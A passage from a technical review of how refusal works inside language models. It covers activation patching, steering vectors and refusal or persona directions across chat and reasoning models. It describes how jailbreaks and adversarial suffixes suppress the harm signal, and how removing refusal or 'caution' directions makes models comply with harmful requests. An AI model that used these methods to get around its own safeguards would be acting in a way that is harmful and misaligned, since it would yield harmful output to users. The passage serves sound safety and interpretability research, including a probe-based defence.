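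Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that a model refuses when asked plainly but answers when the user disguises them. Their method copies activations from the plain version into the disguised one, changing one interpretable direction at one token each time. At each step, it picks the change that should bring the model's first word closest to the original refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, about six such changes were enough on average to restore the refusal.

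The choice of tokens depended on depth. At layer 3, the method mostly selected tokens in the request. At layer 7 it had no strong preference, and by layer 15 it leaned towards the template region, while still selecting some punctuation inside the request. Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly. (The reported preference for punctuation partly repeats the preference for the template, because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation, even the word "assistant".)

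Leong and colleagues added a closing quotation mark to the end of a harmful and a harmless request and patched single states from one run into the other on Gemma 2 2B. In the middle layers, patching the quotation mark had a strong effect, much like patching a template token, although the mark was part of the request. They suggest that models store information at tokens with little meaning. If so, the template region matters more because it is a run of such tokens after the request than because of its special markers, and a question mark or quotation mark can serve partly the same function. This result comes from one pair of prompts on one model, but it agrees with the peak that Hu and colleagues found at the question mark.

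#### Patching a pathway between components

The patches above all overwrite activations at a chosen location. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) instead tested the connection between the attention heads that detect harm and those that write the refusal direction. It swapped only the detection heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts, then measured how much the refusal heads contributed. In five of six models, putting neutral output into a harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in that contribution between the two kinds of run, and putting harmful output into a neutral run closed 39.4% to 70.6%.

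The second figure is larger, as expected if the refusal heads can also get information about harm from elsewhere. In Llama 3, the two effects were only 0.7% and 18.2%, so the detection heads there seem to supply little that the refusal heads depend on. Swapping only the detection heads' output at request positions would test where the model detects harm.

#### Controls for the source of a patch

A patch also needs a control in which the source prompt is the same kind as the prompt being patched. If the template states of one harmful request replace those of another, the model should still refuse. If it stops refusing, the disruption from patching is responsible, since both requests are harmful.

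An attention experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows why a base-model control is useful. On Qwen2.5 1.5B without any safety training, cutting early attention to a forced compliant opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while cutting an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The base model had no trained refusal to restore, so an intervention can change how harmful the output is without acting on a refusal mechanism.

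### Attacks and the harm signal in the template region

If refusal depends on information gathered at the template tokens, successful attacks should weaken the harm signal there. Leong and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B. They built a difference-of-means probe at each layer and template position, set its threshold halfway between the averages for ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and counted how many attacked prompts fell on the harmful side.

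Successful attacks lowered that share at every template position. From the role name onwards, the share for failed attacks started low, climbed steeply in the middle layers and levelled off near the value for undisguised harmful requests. For successful attacks, it rose only a little. Leong and colleagues conclude that the model gathers signs of harm in the middle layers of the template region and that attacks succeed by suppressing this process.

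Some of the contrast was inevitable, because the team sorted the attacks by outcome and the late layers at the last token largely encode the coming reply. The middle-layer rise at the role name is better evidence, since several layers and another token remain before the reply begins. But a low reading in the template region may mean either that the disguise prevented the model from detecting harm in the request at all, or that the model detected harm in the request but failed to carry that information forward. Readings at the instruction-end position suggest that both happen, depending on the attack.

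### Template probes applied to the reply

The same probes work outside the template region. Leong and colleagues collected harmful replies from successful attacks and harmless replies to ordinary requests, then applied the template probes to the first 50 tokens of each. Probes from the middle layers, around layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, separated the two kinds of reply with fairly high and steady accuracy. The model therefore uses a similar direction to encode harm at the template tokens and while it writes. This favours a representation that is general across positions, and it agrees with the header probes that detect harm mid-reply.

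However, a representation can be present at every position without determining whether the model refuses. The models in this test were complying when they wrote the harmful replies, so a readable harm signal in the reply was not enough to make them stop. The position-general *decision* hypothesis also requires the signal to affect refusal at the positions where it appears.

The team's defence comes closer to testing that. It reads the probe at each new token of the reply and, if the reading passes a threshold, adds the harmfulness vector to the residual stream at that token. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each model complied with under three attacks: AIM, a fixed role-play prompt; AmpleGCG, which generates adversarial suffixes; and PAIR.

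| Model and attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

A vector computed in the template region can therefore trigger refusal when applied at positions well outside it. Refusal still required this intervention, which suggests that the signal in an ordinary reply is too weak, or too poorly connected, to trigger refusal alone.

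The way the probe was chosen somewhat inflates the results. For each model, Leong and colleagues picked the layer and position whose probe best classified replies from successful PAIR and AmpleGCG attacks, and they also set the threshold on replies. The results therefore show that the probe's direction carries over from the template region to replies, but they don't test whether its threshold does. The researchers didn't use AIM attacks to select the probe, so the fall in AIM's success rate from 89.3% to zero on Gemma is the most convincing result. They evaluated the method only on attacks, so it is unclear how many harmless replies the added vector would interrupt.

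## Steering by position and by layer

Leong and colleagues' defence adds its vector only to reply tokens. Most steering experiments, including the one that made refusal directions famous, add or remove a vector at every token at once, so they provide less evidence about the role of position.

### Where the refusal direction comes from and where it goes

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. Removing the direction stopped most refusals of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, including one about the physical benefits of yoga.

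To find the direction, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and template position, then tested each resulting candidate on 32 more requests of each kind. Adding a candidate had to raise the average refusal log-odds on harmless requests above zero. Removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might only encode an opening word such as "I". From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

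For nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from the last template token. It came from position −5 for both Llama 3 models and one Yi model, and from position −2 for the smaller Gemma model. In Llama 3, position −5 is the end-of-turn marker right after the request. The selected layers ranged from a quarter to just over three quarters of the way through the model.

The team applied every candidate direction at all token positions, so the experiment compared only the directions, and these positions do not establish where refusal forms. Siu and colleagues point out that choosing a direction and applying it are independent steps. The *extraction position* is where the vector comes from, and the *application position* is where the experimenter adds or removes it.

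Researchers still commonly take a vector from one template position and apply it everywhere. *From Latents to Wires* (2026), a paper on editing language models, uses the 2024 procedure as its baseline. For a Qwen model, it takes the direction from the last template token at layer 19 and removes it at every layer and position.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering at template tokens is much weaker in a reasoning model. It cites Arditi and colleagues for the claim that such steering is often enough to bypass refusal in ordinary chat models. But their steering also covered the request and the reply, so it shows that a direction matters but not where it acts, and it can't support a claim about template tokens alone.

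How much refusal relies on the direction can depend on the system prompt. With the direction removed at every position, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The model probably has a second way of refusing that doesn't need the direction. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

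### Steering one region at a time

To test the effect of position, the experimenter adds the vector only at a chosen set of positions $S$. In the France example, $S$ is the request (positions 6 to 11), the template region (12 to 16) or the reply (17 onwards). The vector, layer and dose stay the same across the three runs. The table assumes harmless requests that the model normally answers, so the runs test where adding the vector can produce a refusal.

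| Where the vector goes | Format gate | Template-position decision | Position-general decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request tokens | Refusals appear | Refusals appear, unless the template states stay at their original values | Refusals appear even if the template states stay at their original values |
| Template tokens | Refusals appear | Refusals appear, at a low dose | Refusals appear about as readily as from an equal number of request tokens |
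| Reply tokens | Refusals appear | Little effect, because the decision has already formed | The model begins to refuse partway through |
| Request or reply tokens, with no template | No refusals | Few refusals | Refusals appear as before |

Leong and colleagues' defence resembles the third row, although they added the vector to replies to harmful requests. The refusals they obtained count against the strictest version of the claim that refusal is decided at the chat-template tokens.

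The reply run needs to be scored on complete replies, because a vector that starts at position 17 comes too late to change the first reply token. Template positions 12 to 15 should be steered in a separate run from position 16, because a late-layer vector at position 16 acts almost directly on the first reply token.

#### What counts as the same dose

A request may have forty tokens and a template region five, so applying the same $\alpha$ to each token adds a different total in each region. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested steering on 100 concepts. Their maximum steering factor was 5 when they steered all prompt tokens, and 50 to 80 when they steered only the last prompt token or the output tokens.

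Matching the number of tokens isn't enough either. Suppose $S$ leaves out the last token $T$, and ignore normalisation. An attention head at $T$ then outputs

$$\sum_{i\le T}A_{T,i}\,x_iW_VW_O\;+\;\alpha\Big(\sum_{i\in S}A_{T,i}\Big)\,r\,W_VW_O$$

The first term is the ordinary output and the second is the vector's direct contribution. The quantity in brackets is the share of the head's attention that falls on $S$. If a head gives 10% of its attention to the request and 30% to the template, the same $\alpha$ makes the direct contribution three times as large for the template. A comparison at one value of $\alpha$ could therefore favour the template because the last token attends to it more. It is better to vary $\alpha$ for each region, plot the refusal rates, and report the attention shares beside them.

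#### Controls

Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector shows how much any disturbance changes refusal. Several are better than one, since a single random vector may happen to do nothing. Sorting the outputs into refusals, full responses and non-responses works well as a coherence check to separate refusals from broken text.

The harmless-request control matters most when the experimenter removes a direction, because removal can damage the model generally. When the experimenter adds a direction, the experiment should include both plainly harmless and borderline requests. A vector that strengthens the model's assessment of harm should affect the borderline requests first, while one that merely makes refusal words more likely should affect both kinds equally.

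Each request should also go through all three runs. Gao and colleagues found that steering outcomes vary from sample to sample even when the vector aligns well with the target concept, so using different requests for different regions adds avoidable noise to the comparison.

#### Steering the prompt and leaving the reply alone

Refusal studies have carried out only parts of this design. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, steered Gemma 2 2B at prompt positions and stopped when the reply began. They wanted to know which early features feed the refusal direction, so they measured how sensitive that direction's strength at layer 15 and the last prompt token $T$ is to each activation at layer 5:

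$$g_i=\nabla_{x_i^{(5)}}\left(\hat r^{\top}x_T^{(15)}\right)$$

They compared these gradients with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable components, and then added the best-matching features to the prompt.

The model normally answers a request for a strategy for hugging a person. With a feature for sexual content added, it refused and cited sexually explicit material. With a feature for infectious disease added, it refused to explain a laboratory experiment with bacteria, citing a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal direction.

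No vector was applied to the reply tokens, so these refusals can't come from pushing the model towards refusal words as it writes. The steering still influences the reply, because the reply attends to the altered prompt. The reasons given in the refusals suggest that the features changed how the model represented the request. However, a commenter on the post cautioned that a model may be set to refuse before it writes a justification, which makes the wording circumstantial evidence.

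The experiment doesn't separate request tokens from template tokens, because the prompt contains both. There is a gradient for every position, but Lee, Breck and Arditi summed the matches over the whole prompt. Reporting the results for each position would show where a small change at layer 5 most affects the refusal direction. The evidence is also limited to three prompts, which Arditi called "very cherry-picked" in a comment collected in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*. He said that the method works for prompts close to the border of refusal.

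### What heads carry and where they look

Another way to localise a vector's effect is to trace it through the model's components. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did this for refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They steered at every prompt and reply token, adding the vector to make the models refuse harmless requests and subtracting it to stop them refusing harmful ones.

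*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that models differ in how many template tokens they have, which can change the best extraction position. Its best vector for Qwen3 came from position −8, which a search of the last five template tokens would have missed.

A steering vector can change a head's attention weights, which its QK circuit computes, or the value states that its OV circuit carries from the attended positions. At every step of the reply, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering, stored the attention weights, and used them in the steered run. In a separate experiment, they did the same with the value states.

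| Part of the steering effect that the experimenters blocked | Average loss of steering success |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads look | 8.8 points |
| All changes in what heads carry | 64.0 points |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to what heads carry | 47.0 points |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.2 points |

With steering, Gemma complied with 80% of harmful requests. It still complied with 74% when the attention weights were frozen, but with only 6% when the values were frozen. If the unsteered models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, freezing the attention weights preserves about nine tenths of the average effect.

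Part of this result follows from applying the vector at every position. A head's attention weights add up to one, so when $S$ contains every position, the bracket in the earlier formula equals one and the direct contribution becomes $\alpha\,rW_VW_O$. Apart from normalisation, this contribution is the same however the head distributes its attention. The experiment also shows that indirect changes in attention matter little. But if the vector were applied only at the template tokens, the contribution would depend on how much attention those tokens receive, and attention patterns could matter a great deal.

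Steering may also take a different route from the one that ordinary prompts take. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when appended to a harmful request. The eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction at the last token normally attend to the request. With the suffix added, their attention moved to the suffix and the refusal direction weakened. This is one suffix on one model, and the attention shift is only a correlation. Still, if the suffix works by changing what these heads attend to, a steering result that hardly depends on what they attend to can't show how the model normally arrives at a refusal. The heads' attention to the request also seems hard to reconcile with Leong and colleagues' finding that the last token mostly reads the template.

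### Different directions with much the same effect

Cheng and colleagues also trained two refusal vectors by other methods. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections between components. About a tenth of all connections recovered 85% of the effect, and the smaller and larger sets for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. A set found with one vector also worked for another, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

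Those vectors all concerned harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The test set had 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each group.

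| Model | Requests to decline: refused after adding one direction | Harmless requests: refused after adding one direction | Refusals stopped by removing one direction | Refusals stopped by removing a mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 93–100% | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65–100% | 70–100% | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 50–97% | 47–100% | 1–74% | 87% |

Whichever direction the team added, refusals usually rose together for both kinds of request, as if all 11 directions acted on the same mechanism. The steering strengths in the table pushed refusal rates close to 100% for most directions, which hides differences between them, but the team saw a broadly similar trade-off at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had no effect on Qwen, where refusal rates stayed at 50% and 47%. Directions built from random features had much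 weaker and less regular effects, so adding just any vector doesn't produce the same result.

By contrast, removing one direction stopped few refusals in most cases, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped most of them. Joad and colleagues' explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and that other features are specific to particular topics and styles.

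If many vectors can cause refusal, success with one of them is weak evidence that the model was using that vector. For example, a direction from the template region may produce refusals when an experimenter adds it to request tokens, even if the model normally has a different representation at those tokens. The added vector may reach the shared core by another path. Removal is the stronger test, though it can fail if a backup mechanism still produces the refusal. Arditi reports that in early experiments on Llama 2, a set of attention heads could induce refusal, but the model still refused strongly when the researchers disabled those heads.

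The findings are another reason not to take low cosine similarity as a sign of separate mechanisms, since dissimilar vectors had nearly the same effects and used nearly the same connections.

For their feature analysis, Joad and colleagues read a fixed template token just before the reply and call it the model's "decision state". They assume that refusal forms there rather than testing it, and they leave earlier positions to future work.

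### A persona that suppresses refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026), Zhong and Li studied steering by layer. They asked whether a model can form a refusal signal but fail to act on it because another direction in the residual stream interferes.

The other direction represents a compliant persona. Zhong and Li gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B some system prompts that called for direct, complete answers and others that called for evasion. They computed the persona vector as the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt, taken at the last prompt token. They then added this vector at layer 20, alone and together with a second intervention, and measured how many of 313 harmful requests the models refused.

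| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, and refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, and refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, and refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
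| Persona, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona, and random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The persona vector nearly eliminated refusals in Llama, but most of the replies that replaced them weren't harmful. Two automatic judges flagged 42.2% of all replies as harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic. On 50 harmless requests, every reply stayed coherent.

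Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether a refusal signal reaches the output, after earlier layers have computed it. They point out that adding the refusal direction in late layers, but not in early ones, restores some refusals, and that removing the persona direction also restores refusals.

#### Removing the persona direction

The most impressive number, 96.8%, is the least informative. At layer 20 the removal follows immediately after the addition, before any other layer has run. With $v$ for the persona vector and $\hat v$ for its unit-length version,

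$$h'=h+\alpha v,\qquad h'-\hat v\hat v^{\top}h'=h-\hat v\hat v^{\top}h$$

The added vector cancels exactly, whatever $\alpha$ is and whatever $v$ represents. This leaves the original activation without its component along $v$, so the result shows only that Llama can refuse without that component. The failure at layer 18, where refusals stayed at 1.9%, is equally unsurprising, because the vector has not been added yet at that point.

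The results at layers 22 and 24 are stronger evidence. By layer 22, two more layers have processed the persona vector, yet removing it there still restored 88% of the refusals that Llama had lost, while removing a random direction restored none. Removing the persona vector at layer 24 restored only half. Most of the suppression therefore still depended on the persona direction at layer 22, but by layer 24 much of it had passed into other directions. In Qwen, the share of refusals restored fell similarly between the two layers.

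Zhong and Li added the persona vector at layer 20, so it could only have an effect from that layer on. The experiment shows that refusal isn't final at layer 20, because a later change can still override it. It doesn't show whether a persona that arises from a prompt, and is present from early layers, affects refusal before layer 20.

#### Adding the refusal direction early and late

The early addition is hard to interpret because the judges disagreed. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, but a second judge scored them near zero for harmfulness and a third found almost no harmful information in them. The replies may well have been incoherent, but Zhong and Li, who tested coherence on harmless requests in several conditions, did not test it in this one.

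A combined run makes it more likely that adding the refusal direction early damages the model. When Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at layer 22 and added the refusal direction at layer 14, Llama refused 31.9% of requests, compared with 85.9% when they removed only the persona direction. Adding the refusal direction lowered refusal by 54 points even with the persona largely removed. They acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removal results.

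Early addition could also have a weak effect without a gate, if later layers compensate for a change made at an earlier one. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) steers several layers at once partly because of this possibility.

Late addition restored 43% of Llama's lost refusals at layer 22 and two thirds at layers 22 and 24 together. Some of these may be refusals in wording only. In the two-layer run, Llama Guard classified 53.7% of all replies as unsafe, but only 24.6% were harmful and had no refusal phrase, so at least 29% contained a refusal phrase and were still classified as unsafe. Removing the persona at layer 22 produced no such mismatch.

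Directions in late layers can lie close to particular words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a late-layer direction in Qwen3 1.7B for a different kind of refusal, in which the model says that it doesn't know. The ten tokens most strongly associated with that direction were all versions of "as", a common opening for such replies.

But a push towards refusal words can't fully explain Zhong and Li's result, because the same late additions caused no refusals on the 50 harmless requests when the persona vector was in place. The added direction seems to have combined with something that still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. This supports the idea that the persona suppresses a signal without erasing it.

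#### Whether the persona is separate from refusal

The persona and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li infer from this that the persona vector doesn't work by cancelling the refusal direction. That inference is reasonable for direct cancellation, but the similarities don't show that persona and refusal are separate mechanisms, because many dissimilar vectors affect refusal in the same way.

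The system prompts add to the doubt because some of those on the evasive side asked for refusals. One began "Refuse to share any substantive information". The difference between the two sets therefore contains some contrast between refusing and answering. A cleaner test would use a persona direction from prompts that vary the character's manner, with equal numbers of refusals on both sides.

### How a gate in the residual stream can look like a template gate

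Zhong and Li kept the chat template in place throughout. Refusal in Llama still almost disappeared without any token changing, so a gate on refusal doesn't have to consist of template tokens.

Refusal could look as if it were decided at the template tokens even if a component of the residual stream controlled it. Suppose the markers around the assistant's turn normally help set that component. Removing them would shift it, and the model would answer harmful requests even though its activations still represented the requests as harmful. An experimenter who changed only the template would see the result that the format-gate hypothesis predicts. Yet the tokens would matter only through their effect on the component, which a system prompt or a steering vector could set to the same value.

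To test this, the experimenter measures the component along $\hat v$ at the last prompt token, with the template and without it, and then sets it by hand to a chosen value $c$:

$$h\leftarrow h-\hat v\hat v^{\top}h+c\,\hat v$$

| Run on harmful requests | If the template acts through this component | If the template acts in some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Template present, component untouched | Refuses | Refuses |
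| Template present, component set to its value without the template | Complies | Refuses |
| Template absent, component untouched | Complies | Complies |
| Template absent, component set to its value with the template | Refuses | Complies |

The second and fourth runs distinguish between the two explanations. Both need a control that steers by the same amount in a random direction, and a set of harmless requests to confirm that the model still answers normally.

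Nobody has yet shown that template tokens set the persona component. Zhong and Li compared their direction with an "assistant axis", which separates a model's default assistant character from characters it plays on request. The cosine similarity was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. If the template works mainly by bringing out the default assistant character, that axis may suit the test better than the compliant persona.

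## Separating activations from written reasoning

Most of these experiments use chat models that begin their reply immediately after the template. A reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, in which it works through the request, and then answers. In DeepSeek's R1 family, one marker opens the reasoning and another closes it. At the prompt-end position, the model therefore predicts the first word of the reasoning, and the answer may begin hundreds of tokens later.

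Written reasoning allows a sharper test because it puts part of the model's computation into text, which an experimenter can save, delete, edit or move to another run. If a steering vector changes the final answer, these operations help show whether it did so by changing the written reasoning.

### Holding, removing and transplanting the reasoning

With $x$ for the request in its template, $R$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the model's output has the probability

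$$P(R,y\mid x)=P(R\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,R)$$

Ordinary steering changes both the written reasoning and the activations. To change only the activations, the experimenter *holds* the reasoning: they save the reasoning from an unsteered run, place it after the prompt in a new run, and let the steered model write only the answer. To change only the reasoning, the experimenter *transplants* reasoning written under steering into an unsteered run. *Removing* the reasoning means placing its closing marker directly after its opening marker. For a finer change, the experimenter can rewrite a single sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

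In May 2026, *Beyond a Single Direction* applied the first three operations to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. The team computed a refusal direction from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones, then steered against it. They tested this on 100 other harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering. The table shows how many it complied with when steered using a vector from the prompt-end position.

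| Reasoning before the answer | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| None | No run | 70% |
| Written under steering | 48% | 94% |

A second vector, taken from the end of the reasoning, gave 43% with the original reasoning in place. The four-point difference is well within sampling error for 100 requests.

In the top row, the wording of the reasoning is fixed, and 61 of the 100 refusals remain when the vector is applied. The left column gives the cleanest comparison of the set because only the text differs between the 0% and 48% runs. In the bottom row, where the vector has already changed the reasoning, applying it raises compliance by another 46 points. The right column compares different reasoning under the same vector. Compliance is 31 points higher with no reasoning than with the original, and another 24 points higher when the model writes new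 reasoning under steering.

The vector and the new text also seem to reinforce each other. If they acted independently across requests, the combined rate would be $1-0.61\times0.52$, or about 68%, rather than the observed 94%. Even if they changed completely different requests, they would account for only 87, so at least seven requests needed both. Those seven are too few to rely on, since the automatic judge disagreed with human labels on 7 of 50 responses in a separate check, but the gap between 68% and 94% is harder to attribute to judging errors.

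### Testing the claim of a shared decision

The team concludes that activations and the chain of thought jointly encode refusal. The results do show that the wording affects the answer but isn't the only influence. However, transplanted text acts by creating new activations, so text and activations aren't two separate stores.

The model may have formed the 52 refusals that remained after the transplant anew, from the harmful request still in the context. The team attributes them to a refusal signal left in the activations, but in an unsteered run the tokens so far fully determine the activations, so nothing carries over from an earlier run.

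Keeping the text of the reasoning fixed doesn't keep its activations fixed. The team calls the intervention "template-token steering", but they applied the vector at every token, including those of the saved reasoning, so the 39% isn't evidence about the template region in particular.

Activation patching could separate the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of its activations. One run would keep the original words but overwrite their residual streams with those computed under steering, then let the unsteered model answer. A second run would steer the model only while it answers, holding the activations at all earlier tokens at their unsteered values. The vector would be acting through the model's processing of the reasoning if the first run produced most of the compliance, or directly on the answer if the second did.

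*TrustMI* (2026) offers a partial comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, using a vector for how far an assistant trusts its user. Although the model wrote its reasoning without steering, the vector still lowered refusals and raised harmful performance on a set of tasks for AI agents. Unsteered reasoning didn't prevent steering from working in that model either, but the vector and the tasks were different.

#### What removing the reasoning changes

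The 70% result lacks a control run with neither the reasoning nor the steering vector. The experiment needs one to show that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. If removing the reasoning alone produced some compliance, part of the 31-point increase would be unrelated to resistance to steering.

Another study suggests that removing the written reasoning doesn't by itself cause compliance. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning short in the same DeepSeek model and a related Qwen model and forced an answer, and refusals became more common. This favours the team's explanation, but the models in that study often complied to begin with, whereas responses to the 100 test requests could only move towards compliance.

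An empty reasoning section is also an unusual input. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified attention heads that focus on the empty span between the section's opening and closing markers when a request is harmful. Disabling these heads weakened refusal more than disabling random heads. The markers in an empty section can apparently work like extra template tokens, where the model can gather information after the request. A better control would replace the original reasoning with text of the same length that restates the request without judging it.

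The content of the original reasoning varies too. One published example gives reasons to decline from the start. Another, which ended in compliance under steering, contains a long plan for the harmful task and only brief mentions of the law and ethics. Reasoning of the second kind, when held fixed, does little to counteract the vector. Sorting the 100 requests by whether the original reasoning contains a decision to refuse would show whether the 39% comes mainly from cases without that decision.

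#### The baseline and chance

All the comparisons start from 0% compliance, which may not describe the model well. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% harmful compliance for the same model on the same benchmark, JailbreakBench. Differences in judges, decoding and request selection could each contribute to the gap.

The team used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each request had exactly one unsteered chain of thought. Another sample might have led to compliance without steering. If so, almost any disturbance could push the model onto a different line of reasoning and appear to reverse a refusal. Steering with random vectors and transplanting other unsteered samples of the reasoning would be two controls for measuring this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes a random-vector control in its tests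 on yes-or-no questions, comparing its steering direction with a random perpendicular one for each example.

### Directions active during reasoning

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, looked for a refusal signal inside the reasoning. They trained probes to predict whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would refuse or answer harmful requests. Probes on the first 150 tokens of the reasoning did better than probes on the preceding template tokens. The corresponding difference-of-means direction was strongest where the model wrote about legal and ethical concerns, so they named it the "caution" direction.

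Removing this direction at every token raised the average harmfulness of the answers from 0.00 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing it only during the reasoning raised the average to 0.69, almost 90% of the full effect. This second intervention didn't change the activations in the prompt and ended before the answer, so its effect must have reached the answer through the reasoning. The result doesn't show whether the words or their activations carried the effect, because the model could also write different words during the intervention.

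A direction computed from the template tokens raised the score only to 0.06, whereas *Beyond a Single Direction* obtained 94% compliance in the same model with a vector from the end of the prompt. The two vectors come from different comparisons. The vector in *Beyond a Single Direction* contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, while the template-token direction contrasts harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. A plausible explanation is that the end of the prompt carries a strong signal of harmfulness but little information about whether the model will refuse, because that still depends on the reasoning.

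If that is right, the end of the template in this model resembles the instruction-end position in Zhao and colleagues' chat models. One team shifted activations and the other removed a component, so confirming the resemblance would require testing both vectors with the same method.

#### An unusual model

In a later version of their paper, Yamaguchi and colleagues add three models and choose the best layer for each direction. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 24 requests that all four models normally refuse.

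| Model | Direction from template tokens removed | Direction from reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The direction from the reasoning works better than the template direction in only one of the four models. That is the Llama model, the only one that *Beyond a Single Direction* tested. The claim that reasoning models resist vectors from template tokens may therefore apply only to that model.

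Removing the direction found in the reasoning also typically lowered scores on difficult benchmarks by 5% to 30% in relative terms. When the team removed the template direction from GPT-OSS-20B, about 40% of its outputs never finished, and the table counts these as zero. Almost all the finished outputs were fully compliant. The average of 0.56 therefore reflects a mix of unfinished and compliant outputs rather than normal refusals.

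### When the reasoning and the request disagree

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examined GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family. OpenAI trained this family to reason about its safety rules before answering. The study combined steering with *prefilling*, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's reasoning and the model continues it. It separated three directions in the residual stream.

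The *harmful* vector represents how harmful the request seems before the model deliberates. Steering with it shifted behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged the model's abilities. The *mismatch* vector represents a mismatch between the reasoning and the prompt, such as harmless reasoning after a harmful request. The third is the usual *refusal* vector.

The refusal vector separated its two classes best of the three, but steering with it made the model deliberate endlessly instead of moving it cleanly between refusing and complying. The unfinished outputs of GPT-OSS-20B look like a similar failure. A direction can therefore separate two classes well even if intervening along it breaks the behaviour before controlling it.

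The mismatch vector affected how much the reasoning influenced the answer. Steering with it in one direction made the model comply almost immediately, and steering in the other produced self-doubt and repeated loops. The model still refused some harmful requests when the team used either harmless prefilled reasoning or mismatch steering alone, but it complied when the team used both. This resembles the combined effect of text and vector in the DeepSeek model. It suggests that one part of the model assesses the request, the written reasoning adds a second assessment, and a separate signal helps determine which assessment prevails.

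Research on topics other than refusal gives that interpretation some support. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found a direction that affects whether a model uses a given step of its reasoning. Adding it at a step containing a planted error could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and subtracting it could make the model disregard the error. Neither result shows that the mismatch vector responds only to coherence. A prompt followed by reasoning that doesn't fit is also unlikely text, so the vector might partly respond to how unlikely the text is. Testing mismatched pairs in which both the request and the reasoning are harmless would help distinguish the two.

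### Whether refusal is settled before the reply begins

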